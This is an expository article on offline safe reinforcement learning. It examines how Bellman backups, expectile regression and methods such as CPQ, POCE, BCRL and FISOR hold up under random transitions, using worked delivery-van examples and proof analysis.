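# Fitting Bellman value functions in offline safe reinforcement learning when transitions are random

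## Background: fixed datasets, Bellman backups and two meanings of safety

In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns from experience which action to take in each situation to maximise total reward over time. In offline reinforcement learning, the program learns only from a fixed dataset that people or other programs produced earlier. Offline safe reinforcement learning adds a limit on harm that the learned behaviour must respect when deployed.

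Offline safe reinforcement learning suits tasks in which trial and error would be dangerous. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, study ship navigation in the Singapore Strait, a narrow and crowded waterway. An untrained program cannot safely experiment there, but ships' transponders already log large quantities of data on position, speed and heading. Similarly, in medicine, the treatment histories of past patients exist, but a partly trained program should not treat new patients.

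Most methods in the field use a value function, which summarizes what may happen after a given state as one number. An algorithm fits this function to a Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the value of the next state.

### States, actions and recorded transitions

The standard model is the Markov decision process. It has states s, actions a, a reward r(s, a), a distribution over starting states, and a transition probability P(s′ | s, a), which is the probability that action a in state s leads to next state s′. For a car, the state might include position, speed and road surface, and the action might be a steering angle and a braking force. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

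The dynamics are deterministic if P always puts all its weight on a single next state, and stochastic if the same state and action can lead to several next states. Braking on dry asphalt is close to deterministic, but the same braking on ice may end in a controlled stop or a slide.

A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. To compare policies, we add up the rewards along a trajectory, weighting a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead has a weight of about 0.37.

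A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost c(s, a) ≥ 0 and a limit ℓ. The task is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted reward among those whose expected discounted cost is at most ℓ. If the cost of each step is at most c_max, the discounted total is at most c_max/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and c_max = 1, a meaningful limit therefore lies between 0 and 100. The cost value of a state, or of a state-action pair, is the expected discounted sum of future costs from it.

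The dataset is a list of tuples (s, a, r, c, s′), each containing a state, the action taken there, the resulting reward and cost, and the next state. The policy or mixture of policies that produced these tuples is called the behaviour policy. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) distinguishes data that come as whole trajectories from data that consist of independent draws of states and actions. Driving logs are trajectories, so they contain only states that some driver reached. In both kinds of data, each tuple records one next state but not the probability of reaching it. If a car had a 98 per cent chance of crossing an icy bridge safely and did so, the log records only the safe crossing.

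### The ordinary Bellman equation as repeated regression

Fix a policy π and write Q(s, a) for the cost value of taking action a in state s and following π from then on. With c₀, c₁, c₂ for the costs at successive steps, three lines give the ordinary Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … | s₀ = s, a₀ = a]

= c(s, a) + γ E[c₁ + γc₂ + … | s₀ = s, a₀ = a]

= c(s, a) + γ E[Q(s′, a′)], with s′ drawn from P(· | s, a) and a′ from π(· | s′).

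The second line takes the first cost out of the sum. The third uses the Markov property. Once s′ and a′ are known, the remaining expected sum is Q(s′, a′) by definition. The argument doesn't require a unique next state, because the expectation is over all possible next states.

The equation also gives a way to compute Q. Inserting any guess for Q on the right-hand side produces a new guess on the left, and this update is called the Bellman backup. If two guesses differ by at most d anywhere, their backups differ by at most γd, because the backup averages the differences and then multiplies them by γ. Repeated backups therefore converge to the same function from any starting guess. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) explains that this function is the true value of the policy. Replacing the average over a′ with a minimum over a′ gives the lowest cost that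 any policy could achieve. For rewards, the minimum becomes a maximum.

An exact backup requires P, which the offline learner does not have. Fitted Q iteration, the method that Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel (2005), in *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*, named and tested, replaces the exact backup with ordinary supervised learning. It starts from Q₀ = 0 everywhere. In round N it turns every tuple into a training example whose input is (s, a) and whose target is the recorded signal plus γ times the best value of Q_{N−1} at the recorded next state. A regression on these examples gives Q_N. Applied to costs, the target is

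c + γ min over a′ of Q_{N−1}(s′, a′).

Each round uses the same inputs and changes only the targets. The first round fits the immediate cost, the second fits costs over two steps, and so on. A hazard ten steps ahead therefore first affects the value of the present state in round eleven. Ernst and colleagues also bound the loss in return from stopping early. With rewards of at most 1 in size and γ = 0.95, the policy obtained after 176 rounds comes within 0.1 of the best possible return if the regressions are exact, which in practice they are not. The fitted sequence is guaranteed to converge for some averaging methods, such as nearest neighbours with fixed weights, but many other regression methods, including neural networks, lack that guarantee.

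Much of the later analysis depends on why a recorded next state can stand in for a probability distribution. Suppose that Q_{N−1} is exact. Under deterministic dynamics, the target computed from a tuple equals Q_N(s, a). Under stochastic dynamics, Ernst and colleagues observe, the target is one draw of a random quantity whose mean is Q_N(s, a). Least-squares regression estimates conditional means, and the Bellman equation also averages over next states, so with enough data the fit still arrives at the right value. If 2 per cent of fast crossings of the icy bridge cost 1 and the rest cost nothing, the fitted value approaches 0.02, although no tuple has that target.

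### Actions that the data do not contain

The minimum over a′ includes actions that nobody ever took in s′, and for these the fitted function's value is a guess unsupported by data. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the resulting mistake extrapolation error. They demonstrated it on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In one test, two copies of the same learning algorithm trained side by side for a million steps on identical data, but only one chose the actions that produced the data. The other did much worse in every trial. In another test, the data came from a trained expert, and the offline learner soon drifted to actions the expert had not taken, while its value estimates diverged.

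A learner that interacts with its environment can correct such errors by trying the overrated action, getting a poor result and lowering the estimate. An offline learner cannot do this, and the optimisation step makes the problem worse because maximising reward or minimising cost tends to favour actions whose value the fit overestimates or whose danger it underestimates. If the logs contain no sharp swerve at high speed on ice, the fit may well assign that swerve a low cost, and the next backup passes the low cost on to every state that leads there.

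This problem is generally called distribution shift, the difference between the states and actions in the dataset and those the learned policy meets. Some shift is unavoidable, since a policy must act differently from the recorded behaviour to improve on it. A method can take the minimum only over actions that the behaviour policy takes with positive probability, which removes the pure guesses but not the sampling error. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that Q-learning, a close relative of fitted Q iteration, converges on a fixed dataset to the solution of a different decision process, whose transition probabilities are the recorded frequencies. If fast crossings of the bridge fail 2 per cent of the time, a log of 40 such crossings has a 45 per cent chance of containing no failures, in which case the learner solves a process where fast crossings never fail.

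### Expectile regression

Restricting the minimum to recorded actions seems to call for a model of the behaviour policy, which is itself hard to learn. Expectile regression avoids this. Powell and Newey (1987), in *Asymmetric Least Squares Estimation and Testing*, developed it in econometrics as a variant of least squares that treats positive and negative errors differently. Let u be the target minus the fitted value. The loss is

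|τ − 1(u < 0)| u²,

where 1(u < 0) equals 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. Targets above the fit get weight τ and targets below it get weight 1 − τ. At τ = 0.5 the result is the ordinary mean. As τ rises towards 1 the fit moves up, and in the limit it reaches the largest value that the targets can take.

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) brought the expectile loss into offline reinforcement learning in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*. They fit a state value V(s) to the values Q(s, a) of the recorded actions with τ above 0.5, and use V(s′) in the backup in place of the maximum over actions, so the learner never evaluates an action outside the dataset. They fit Q separately by least squares, so that an action does not get a high value just because it happened to lead to a good next state.

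Smaller safety values are better, so Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) reverse the loss to |τ − 1(u > 0)| u² in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*. This pulls the fit towards the minimum. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses the same reversed loss for cars, learning the safety values purely by regression on a large fixed dataset of extreme driving.

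How close the fit comes to the true extreme depends on the data as well as on τ. Suppose that the recorded actions in some state have value 1 with frequency p and value 0 otherwise. Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives the fitted value

τp / (τp + (1 − τ)(1 − p)),

a formula that Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use for yes-or-no safety targets. At τ = 0.9, a frequency of one half gives 0.9, close to the true maximum of 1. A frequency of one tenth gives only 0.5, although the maximum is still 1. The reversed loss mirrors this. If half of the recorded actions are free of cost and the others cost 1, the fit is 0.1, and if only a tenth are free of cost it is 0.5, while the true minimum is 0 in both cases. A safe action that drivers rarely chose therefore leaves the state looking more dangerous than it is. Raising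 τ to 0.99 brings the 0.5 down to about 0.08, at the price of leaning heavily on a few data points.

### Two safety requirements

So far safety has meant the CMDP's requirement that expected total cost stay under a limit. Zheng and colleagues call this a soft constraint and note that earlier offline safe methods had all adopted it. The alternative, a hard or state-wise constraint, uses a violation signal h(s) that is positive when a state breaks the safety rule and at most zero otherwise, and requires h(s_t) ≤ 0 at every step t. Setting c = max(h, 0) turns the signal into a cost, but the two requirements remain different. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give collision avoidance for autonomous cars as a typical state-wise rule. Whether a car is in a collision depends on its current state, and avoiding collisions on other trips does not offset it.

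For example, suppose a delivery van drives on a road that is dry except for one icy bridge. Let h be the number of metres by which the van is outside its lane, negative while it is inside. At 80 km/h the van slides out of its lane on 2 per cent of crossings and ends up one metre outside, where the trip stops at a cost of 1. At 30 km/h it never slides, but it arrives later. The limit on expected total cost is 0.05. Driving fast has an expected cost of at most 0.02 and earns more reward, so a method that solves the CMDP correctly will choose it. The policy meets the limit on expected cost, but the van still leaves its lane about twenty times in a thousand trips, which violates the requirement that it always stay inside.

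A limit on expected cost can still limit the chance of a violation. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways of writing a safety constraint, one of which limits the violation probability, the chance that a trajectory ever contains an unsafe step. This probability is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps, so if each unsafe step costs 1 and there is no discounting, an expected-cost limit of 0.05 keeps it at or below 5 per cent. A limit of 1 or more gives no useful bound. With discounting, the bound can fail. For example, with γ = 0.99, a policy that is certain to leave the lane at step 300, and only then, has an expected cost of 0.049, which meets the 0.05 limit even though the violation probability is 1.

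Setting the limit on expected total cost to zero rules out violations except with probability zero, because costs are never negative. Zheng and colleagues object that a fitted function will hardly ever return exactly zero, so in practice somebody has to choose a small positive threshold, and the set of acceptable policies becomes very narrow. They instead fit the feasible value, which in a deterministic system is the largest violation signal on the future path under the safest policy. It is at most zero exactly when some policy can avoid every future violation, and the states where this holds form the feasible set. Because the feasible value can be clearly negative as well as positive, a small fitting error does less harm than it does to a cost value that must equal zero.

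The definition refers to "the future path", but on ice the van could follow many paths. The requirement therefore needs restating, usually as avoiding violations with probability one. This is so strict that if the slow van slid once in 100,000 crossings, no policy that uses the bridge would qualify. The Bellman equation for the feasible value, which takes a maximum over time instead of the ordinary equation's sum, also assumes a single future path, and *Safe Score Matching* (2026) states it only for deterministic dynamics.

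We can still fit a regression to the van's logs. If it returns −0.3 for the approach to the bridge, then in a deterministic world this would mean that the safest policy always keeps the van at least 30 centimetres inside its lane. But in the logs, the same state and action sometimes precede a slide and sometimes do not, and the regression combines both outcomes into one value. This is harmless for the expected cost, which is itself an average. For the other safety values, it is an open question what the regression's output means when the next state is random.

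## Proofs about expected-cost backups: valid under noise, but not as a running budget

The ordinary Bellman equation gives the true expected cost even when transitions are random, because its backup averages over next states. In

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

the value V(s′) appears only inside an average, so apart from the constant c the right-hand side is linear in V. For a fixed policy π, let P^π be the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state-action pair to the next. The backup then reads Q = c + γP^πQ. For the lowest achievable cost, V(s′) is the minimum of Q(s′, a′) over a′. A minimum is not linear, but here it stands inside the average, which is the right order, because the agent sees which state it has reached before it chooses an action there.

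Suppose a delivery van sets out towards a mountain pass and finds it clear or icy with equal chance. On a clear pass, the lowest-cost route costs 0 and a faster one costs 5. On an icy pass, the lowest-cost route costs 10 and a faster one costs 20. Setting out costs nothing, the trip ends after the pass, and γ = 1. A policy that always takes the lowest-cost route has an expected cost of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 at the start, so it meets a limit of 5. But half the trips under that policy cost 0 and the other half cost 10, twice the limit. Since costs are never negative, an expected total of 5 means that at most one trip in ten costs 50 or more (Markov's inequality), but it does not limit the cost of any single trip.

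The linear backup can evaluate a given policy and find the one with the lowest expected cost, but finding the best-rewarded policy under a cost limit is harder. *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (2023) uses linear programming because the Bellman optimality equations may fail in a CMDP. For example, suppose that the van is equally likely to reach town A or town B, that an optional delivery in A costs 10 and earns 8, and that the limit on expected cost is 5. If B adds no cost, the van can make the delivery every time it reaches A, because the expected cost is 5. If B offers the same option, always delivering in both towns raises the expected cost to 10, which exceeds the limit. The right action in A therefore depends on what the policy does in B, but a backup at A uses only what can follow A.

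### Two earlier methods: CPQ and POCE

Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build the limit into the reward backup. Their method, CPQ, fits one value function, or critic, to costs and another to rewards. The cost fit includes an extra term that raises the cost values of unfamiliar actions, which CPQ detects with a model of the behaviour policy. The reward target is

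r + γ E[1(Q_c(s′, a′) ≤ ℓ) Q_r(s′, a′)], with a′ from π,

where 1(·) is an indicator, as in the expectile loss. A next action that looks too costly, whether dangerous or merely unfamiliar, thus contributes no future reward. The policy then maximises the reward value after the same filter.

If we hold the policy and the cost critic fixed, this reward backup shrinks the difference between any two guesses to at most γ times its size, under any transition probabilities, because the indicator only multiplies values by 0 or 1. Xu and colleagues don't prove this separately, but it is easy to check. This doesn't show that the whole algorithm converges, since the policy and the cost critic change during training and an indicator can flip after a tiny change in a cost value.

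What they do prove first concerns the cost critic. Its fixed point is the true cost value plus

(α/2)(I − γP^π)⁻¹[ν/π_β],

where α is the weight of the extra term, ν is the distribution of unfamiliar actions, π_β is the behaviour policy and I is the identity matrix. Random transitions do no harm here, because P^π already contains their probabilities, and the added quantity is never negative, so the exact fixed point never understates the cost. The proof does contain a slip, in that it treats I − γP^π as having no negative entries. The conclusion survives without that step. The inverse matrix equals I + γP^π + γ²(P^π)² + …, which is at least as large as I in every entry, so α = 2εℓ is enough to lift every penalised action to the limit, where ε is the largest ratio of π_β to ν among those actions.

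However, the theorem assumes that the behaviour policy takes every penalised action with positive probability, so it leaves out actions that never occur in the data, which the method needs it to cover. The inverse matrix also carries the penalty back to every state from which the policy may reach a penalised action. This can raise the cost values of familiar actions, which Xu and colleagues intend to leave unchanged.

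Part of CPQ's second theorem is that the policy's learned cost value ends up at or below ℓ in every state of the dataset. This cannot hold in general when transitions are random. With ℓ = 5, for example, the lowest possible cost from an icy pass is 10. The filter sets the value of every action there to zero, so the action values don't favor the crossing that costs 10 over the one that costs 20. If the policy takes the latter, the expected cost of the trip is at least 10. The filter also distorts the reward. If finishing the trip earns 8 in either weather, setting out is worth 8, but the filtered backup gives it a value of at most 4. These problems arise because CPQ applies ℓ to each state separately, whereas the CMDP applies it to an average over the states that may follow.

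The same theorem bounds the gap in reward between the learned values and the best safe policy that the data support. The bound contains the factor 4γ/(1 − γ)³, which is about 4 million at γ = 0.99. With rewards of at most 1, no value can exceed 100, and the bound falls below 100 only if the squared regression error is under about 6 × 10⁻⁸. The bound therefore describes how errors propagate but is too loose to guarantee performance in practice. In tests on three simulated robots, CPQ met the cost limit and earned more reward than the methods it was compared with. Its costs were sometimes below the limit because the detector had mistakenly penalised familiar actions.

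Guan, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *POCE*, leave the reward target alone and add a penalty to the reward fit that lowers the values of unseen actions. Their conditional Bellman operator acts on costs. For an action that the behaviour policy takes, it computes

c + γ E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)].

For any other action, the operator substitutes the highest cost value among the recorded actions in the same state. It takes the maximum over a′ because underestimating the cost is dangerous.

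Guan and colleagues state that this operator is a γ-contraction. Their proof is correct for recorded actions, and it still holds with random transitions because the expectation only averages differences. It fails as written for unrecorded actions, because it gets its factor γ by inserting an additional backup that the stated operator lacks. The operator copies a value from the same state without discounting it, so if two guesses differ by d everywhere, their values for an unrecorded action still differ by d after one application. Two applications in a row do shrink every difference by at least a factor of γ, because the copied value has by then gone through a backup. The operator therefore still converges to a unique fixed point, but it may need up to twice as many applications as claimed.

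Guan and colleagues' own derivation puts the operator's fixed point exactly at the cost value of the "optimal" policy within the data, which is the highest-cost policy because the operator takes a maximum over costs. They nevertheless describe the fixed point as lying between this value and that of the behaviour policy, and conclude that it stays close to the true values. If drivers have used all four crossings of the pass, the operator values a clear pass at 5, an icy one at 20 and the start at 12.5. The lowest-cost policy costs 5, so a method that relies on these values would reject a policy that meets the limit. This caution is still of some use when the critics are neural networks. When Guan and colleagues removed the conditional operator in a simulated navigation task, reward rose slightly and the policy broke its cumulative cost limit.

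POCE also handles a limit on the cost of each step. It stores the highest cost so far in the state and counts only increases above it, so the increases along a trajectory add up to its highest cost. Guan and colleagues then limit the expected sum of these increases and treat this as equivalent to limiting the highest cost. The two agree if only one trajectory is possible. But if half of all trajectories have a highest cost of 0 and the other half 1, the average of 0.5 meets a limit of 0.8 even though half of the trajectories exceed it.

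Both methods now serve mainly as baselines. *CORMA* (2026), a sequence model for several simultaneous cost limits, is still compared with POCE. Newer analyses don't always deal with randomness either. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a sequence model with a penalty based on learned reward and cost values, and analyses it for nearly deterministic CMDPs.

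### Keeping a running budget

Neither CPQ nor POCE tracks how much of the limit a trajectory has already used. An alternative is to subtract each cost from the limit as it occurs and choose actions based on what remains. For some constraints, this is the right approach. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (2020) considers a hard budget of 0.5 that ends the episode when it runs out. One action costs exactly 0.5 and earns 0.5. Another meets the limit on average but ends half the episodes without reward, so its average reward is only 0.4. A method that checks only expected cost picks the second action. In another example, the right action depends on the remaining budget as well as the state. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) requires the running total to stay within budget at every step with probability one, and proves that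 including the exact total in the state turns the task into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. On the mountain trip, no policy satisfies that requirement with a budget of 5, because an icy pass costs at least 10.

Brahmanage and Kumar's method, budget-conditioned reachability (BCRL), uses a budget for the weaker requirement of the CMDP, a limit on expected total cost. From here on, V(s) and Q(s, a) stand for the lowest expected discounted cost that any policy can achieve from a state or a state-action pair. BCRL adds a budget δ to the state, so the policy acts on the pair (s, δ). The policy may choose only admissible actions, which are those with Q(s, a) ≤ δ. If V(s) ≤ δ, at least one action is admissible, namely the one with the lowest Q(s, a). Since V and Q don't depend on rewards, the learner can compute them first and then maximise reward among admissible actions, without adjusting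 a penalty weight between reward and cost.

What remains is a rule for the next budget δ′. Exact tracking uses

δ′ = (δ − c(s, a))/γ.

Dividing by γ converts the remaining budget to the next step's scale, because the original total discounts that step's costs by one more factor of γ. Under deterministic dynamics, an admissible action satisfies c + γV(s′) = Q(s, a) ≤ δ, so V(s′) ≤ (δ − c)/γ = δ′. The next state therefore also has an admissible action, and so on for the rest of the trajectory. Because each cost equals δ − γδ′, the discounted costs telescope to the initial budget minus a nonnegative remainder, so they never exceed the budget. Brahmanage and Kumar also prove the converse, that every deterministic policy within the limit chooses only admissible actions.

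Under stochastic dynamics, Q(s, a) includes the average of V(s′) over next states, and a particular next state can need far more than that average. On the mountain trip with a budget of 5, setting out is admissible because Q = 5. Setting out has zero cost, so exact tracking leaves the van a budget of 5 at the pass in either weather. If the pass is clear, the van may take the faster way, at a cost of 5. If the pass is icy, no action is admissible, and even the lowest-cost crossing costs 10. The average cost is then 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.5, which is 50% over the limit. On clear trips, the van uses up spare budget that was needed to offset the icy trips and meet the CMDP's limit.

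Storing a running total in the state can be valid. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) stores one for a related problem, in which the expected total of a useful quantity must reach a minimum under the worst plausible transition probabilities. It imposes the constraint once, on the expectation at the start, and proves that the resulting problem is equivalent to the original. Exact tracking in BCRL goes wrong because it compares the remaining total with the amount required from each next state separately.

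### The soft update and its proof

Brahmanage and Kumar replace exact tracking with

δ′ = V(s′) + (δ − Q(s, a))/γ.

The difference δ − Q(s, a) is the slack, the amount by which the budget exceeds the lowest expected cost after action a. The rule gives each next state a budget equal to its lowest expected cost plus the same slack, rescaled by γ. On the mountain trip the slack is 0, so the budget becomes 0 on a clear pass and 10 on an icy one. The van must take the lowest-cost route in both cases, and its average cost is 5. With an initial budget of 7, the slack would be 2 and the budgets at the pass would be 2 and 12. The budget is an allowance for expected future cost, not money left in an account. The rule resets it once the next state is known, so it can rise from 5 to 10 when the pass is icy.

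The earlier *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (2019) also puts a budget in the state, but its policy chooses the next budget together with the action, before the next state is known. In BCRL, the budget depends on the next state, and the proof relies on this dependence.

Theorem 3.8 of BCRL assumes that the limit ℓ is at least the average of V over starting states. For a random starting state s₀, the initial budget is V(s₀) + ℓ − E[V(s₀)]. The theorem states that every policy restricted to admissible actions always has one available, has an expected cost of at most δ from any admissible pair (s, δ), and meets the CMDP's limit.

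The proof needs two facts. Admissibility makes the slack non-negative, so δ′ ≥ V(s′), and the next state has an admissible action however the transition turns out. The other fact is an identity:

c + γE[δ′] = c + γE[V(s′)] + δ − Q(s, a) = δ.

The last step is the linear Bellman equation for Q, so the immediate cost and the average discounted next budget add up exactly to the current budget. Induction on the number of steps then shows that the expected cost stays within the budget. The cost of one step is at most Q(s, a), hence at most δ. If the expected cost over h steps never exceeds the budget, then over h + 1 steps it is at most c + γE[δ′] = δ. Letting h grow covers the infinite sum, and averaging the initial budgets over starting states gives ℓ. If the dynamics are deterministic, Q(s, a) = c + γV(s′), and the soft update reduces to exact tracking.

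A change of variable makes the rule easier to interpret. Let x = δ − V(s) be the spare budget in a state, and let A = Q(s, a) − V(s) be the extra expected cost of the chosen action compared with the cheapest one. The soft update then becomes

x′ = (x − A)/γ.

The formula no longer depends on the next state, so in BCRL only the agent's choices change the spare budget. Finding the pass icy leaves the budget unchanged, while choosing a faster route reduces it by the same amount whatever happens afterwards.

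### Testing the theorem

Unrolled over time, this form of the rule requires the discounted sum of extra costs to stay within the initial spare budget on every trajectory, whereas the CMDP requires this only on average. In the example of the two towns, V is 0 everywhere and the van reaches A with a budget of 5. The delivery in A costs 10, so BCRL forbids it and the van earns nothing, while the best CMDP policy makes the delivery whenever it can and earns 4 on average. Brahmanage and Kumar acknowledge that their constraint can be stricter than the original one, and report only a small loss of reward in a grid world where they could compute the optimum. Reward can be lost in this way even without random transitions. If the van always reaches A, a policy that tosses a coin to decide whether to make the delivery has an expected cost of 5 and meets the limit, but BCRL rules out any action with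 Q above the budget, however rarely the policy would choose it. The converse theorem for deterministic dynamics does not apply here because it covers only deterministic policies.

Having several limits at once causes a more serious problem. Brahmanage and Kumar describe an extension with one budget per type of cost, in which an action must be admissible for all of them. The guarantee that an admissible action exists no longer holds. Suppose that one road costs 1 in collision risk and 0 in battery charge, that the other costs 0 and 1, and that both limits are 0.5. The lowest achievable value of each cost is 0, so each limit can be met on its own, but neither road is admissible for both. A coin toss between the roads would satisfy both limits in the CMDP. The extension therefore needs the further assumption that some action always satisfies all the budgets together.

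The theorem also assumes that V and Q are exact, but offline learning only estimates them. One common bias is that expectile regression tends to put V above the true minimum. Both facts in the proof remain true despite this bias, as long as Q = c + γE[V(s′)] holds exactly and V is at least the smallest Q in each state, but ℓ has to start higher. Errors in the Bellman equation itself break the guarantee. If Q falls short of c + γE[V(s′)] by up to e, the same induction allows the expected cost to exceed the budget by e/(1 − γ), which is 1 for e = 0.01 and γ = 0.99. On the mountain trip, suppose the critic estimates the cheapest icy crossing at 6 when it really costs 10. It then values the start at 3, so the slack becomes 2. If some clear crossing costs 2, a van that takes it when the pass is clear and incurs 10 when the pass is icy averages 6 against a limit of 5.

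Errors in this direction are a realistic worry. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that methods trained on other policies' data can underestimate cost badly enough to break the limit. Some guarantees for expected-cost limits do account for estimation error. Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025) prove one in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, but for a different algorithm.

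BCRL has no built-in correction for such errors, because the observed cost does not appear in the soft update. Under exact tracking, a van's budget shrinks when it incurs unexpected costs, but the soft update sets the budget from the critic's values alone. If the critic underestimates the cost of a route, the van can keep incurring costs there with no effect on its budget.

The learned version also enforces admissibility only indirectly. For each recorded transition, BCRL draws a budget between the estimated Q(s, a) and the largest possible total, so every action in the enlarged dataset is admissible for its budget. The policy then learns by weighted imitation of those actions. Brahmanage and Kumar found that they needed no extra penalty in practice, but the trained network can still give some probability to inadmissible actions, and the theorem covers only policies that give them none.

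## Proofs about worst-violation backups: where the maximum and the average conflict

In the expected-cost backup, the value of the next state appears only inside an average. The backup for the feasible value puts a maximum around it:

V(s) = max{h(s), min over a of V(s′)}.

When an action can lead to several next states, a method has to combine the maximum with an average over those states, and the result depends on which it takes first. The order doesn't matter when each action leads to a single next state, because there is nothing to average.

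### From reachability analysis to FISOR

The equation comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that computes the states from which a controller can keep a system out of a failure set. The classical method solves a partial differential equation on a grid of states. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, put its practical limit at about six state dimensions, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The classical theory handles uncertainty by including a disturbance, such as wind, and assuming that it always does the most harm it can within known bounds.

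The version that entered reinforcement learning dropped the disturbance. For a fixed policy that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the derivation takes three lines:

V(s₀) = max{h(s₀), h(s₁), h(s₂), …}

= max{h(s₀), max{h(s₁), h(s₂), …}}

= max{h(s₀), V(s₁)}.

For the safest policy, V(s₁) becomes a minimum over actions. This minimum can go inside the outer maximum because h(s₀) does not depend on the action. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, credit this optimal form to Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, and prove a general form that holds for any policy. They needed it because the safest policy ignores reward, and they wanted to train one policy that seeks reward while keeping its own worst violation at or below zero.

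As it stands, the equation is a poor basis for learning. If two guesses differ by d, their backups may still differ by d, so errors need not shrink. The solution also isn't unique. If h never exceeds 25, for example, V = 100 in every state satisfies the equation. Starting from V = h works because n rounds of backups then give the worst violation over the next n steps. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (2018) nevertheless treats this dependence on the starting guess as a reason to change the formulation. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary bellman operator* (2024) reports the same two defects for critics that only classify states as safe or unsafe.

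Fisac and colleagues' remedy is a discounted equation:

V(s) = (1 − γ)h(s) + γ max{h(s), min over a of V(s′)}.

This backup is a contraction. If two guesses at the value function differ by at most d, neither the maximum nor the minimum over actions can increase that difference. The term (1 − γ)h(s) is the same for both guesses and cancels, so after one backup they differ by at most γd, and convergence follows as for the ordinary backup. As γ approaches 1, the solution approaches the undiscounted worst violation, but convergence slows down. Shrinking an initial error to 1 per cent of its size takes about 460 rounds at γ = 0.99 and about 4,600 at γ = 0.999.

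Zheng and colleagues brought this equation to fixed datasets in a method they call FISOR. It fits two functions. The state value V_h follows the values Q_h(s, a) of the recorded actions under the reversed expectile loss, with τ = 0.9, and so stands in for the minimum over actions. The action value Q_h minimises the squared distance to the target

(1 − γ)h(s) + γ max{h(s), V_h(s′)},

where s′ is the one next state in the tuple. For caution, FISOR trains two copies of Q_h and uses the larger output.

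The sign of V_h determines the policy's objective. Where V_h(s) ≤ 0, the policy imitates recorded actions with a weight that grows with their reward, and actions with Q_h above zero get no weight. Where V_h(s) > 0, it ignores reward and favours the actions with the lowest Q_h. If V_h has the wrong sign at a state, the policy is therefore trained on the wrong objective there.

### Where the argument needs a single next state

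The first line of the derivation assumes deterministic dynamics. If s₁ is random, then so is max{h(s₀), h(s₁), …}, and V(s₀) is undefined until we choose how to reduce that random quantity to one number. Yu and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, restricting transition probabilities to 0 and 1, and call it reasonable for safe control. The assumption is common. The overview in Ganai and colleagues' survey includes seven methods that learn without a model of the dynamics. It lists five as deterministic, including those of Fisac and colleagues and Yu and colleagues, and only one, Ganai's own earlier RESPO, as built for stochastic dynamics.

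Zheng and colleagues do not state that they assume deterministic transitions. Their decision process has random transitions, yet they define the feasible value as the maximum of h along "the" trajectory of a policy, with no expectation. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) adopts both the definition and the backup. A toy experiment in the FISOR paper also relies on determinism. To find the true feasible set for a simulated vehicle, Zheng and colleagues run the safest manoeuvre, full braking while turning away from the hazard, and count the starting state as feasible if no collision follows. One run is enough to establish this only if every run from that state would end the same way. The learned region matched this reference well, which supports the method for deterministic systems.

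### Three values that noise pulls apart

With a fixed policy, the only randomness comes from the transitions and possibly the policy's own choices. The following three quantities are equal when both the dynamics and the policy are deterministic, but can differ when either is random.

The expected worst violation, W(s) = E[max over t of h(s_t)], takes the worst moment of each trajectory and averages over trajectories.

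The outer-average value solves V_out(s) = E[max{h(s), V_out(s′)}], with the average outside the maximum. Apart from discounting, FISOR's regression estimates this value, because a squared loss fits the mean of its targets and each target is a maximum computed from one next state.

The inner-average value solves V_in(s) = max{h(s), E[V_in(s′)]}, with the average inside.

They always come in the order W ≥ V_out ≥ V_in. The proof rests on a case of Jensen's inequality. For a constant k and a random number X, max{k, X} is never below k and never below X, so its average is at least k and at least E[X]. Hence

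E[max{k, X}] ≥ max{k, E[X]}.

Because the undiscounted equations have many solutions, we start all three quantities from h and extend them one step at a time. We assume the order holds for n steps. Over n + 1 steps, the expected worst violation from s is E[max{h(s), M}], where M is the worst violation from s′ onwards. Given s′, the mean of M is W(s′) over n steps, so by the inequality this expectation is at least E[max{h(s), W(s′)}]. Since W(s′) ≥ V_out(s′), it is also at least E[max{h(s), V_out(s′)}], which is the outer-average value over n + 1 steps. Applying the inequality again shows that the outer-average value is at least max{h(s), E[V_out(s′)]}, and therefore at least max{h(s), E[V_in(s′)]}, the inner-average value. All three quantities rise with n and never exceed the highest h, so they converge and the order holds in the limit.

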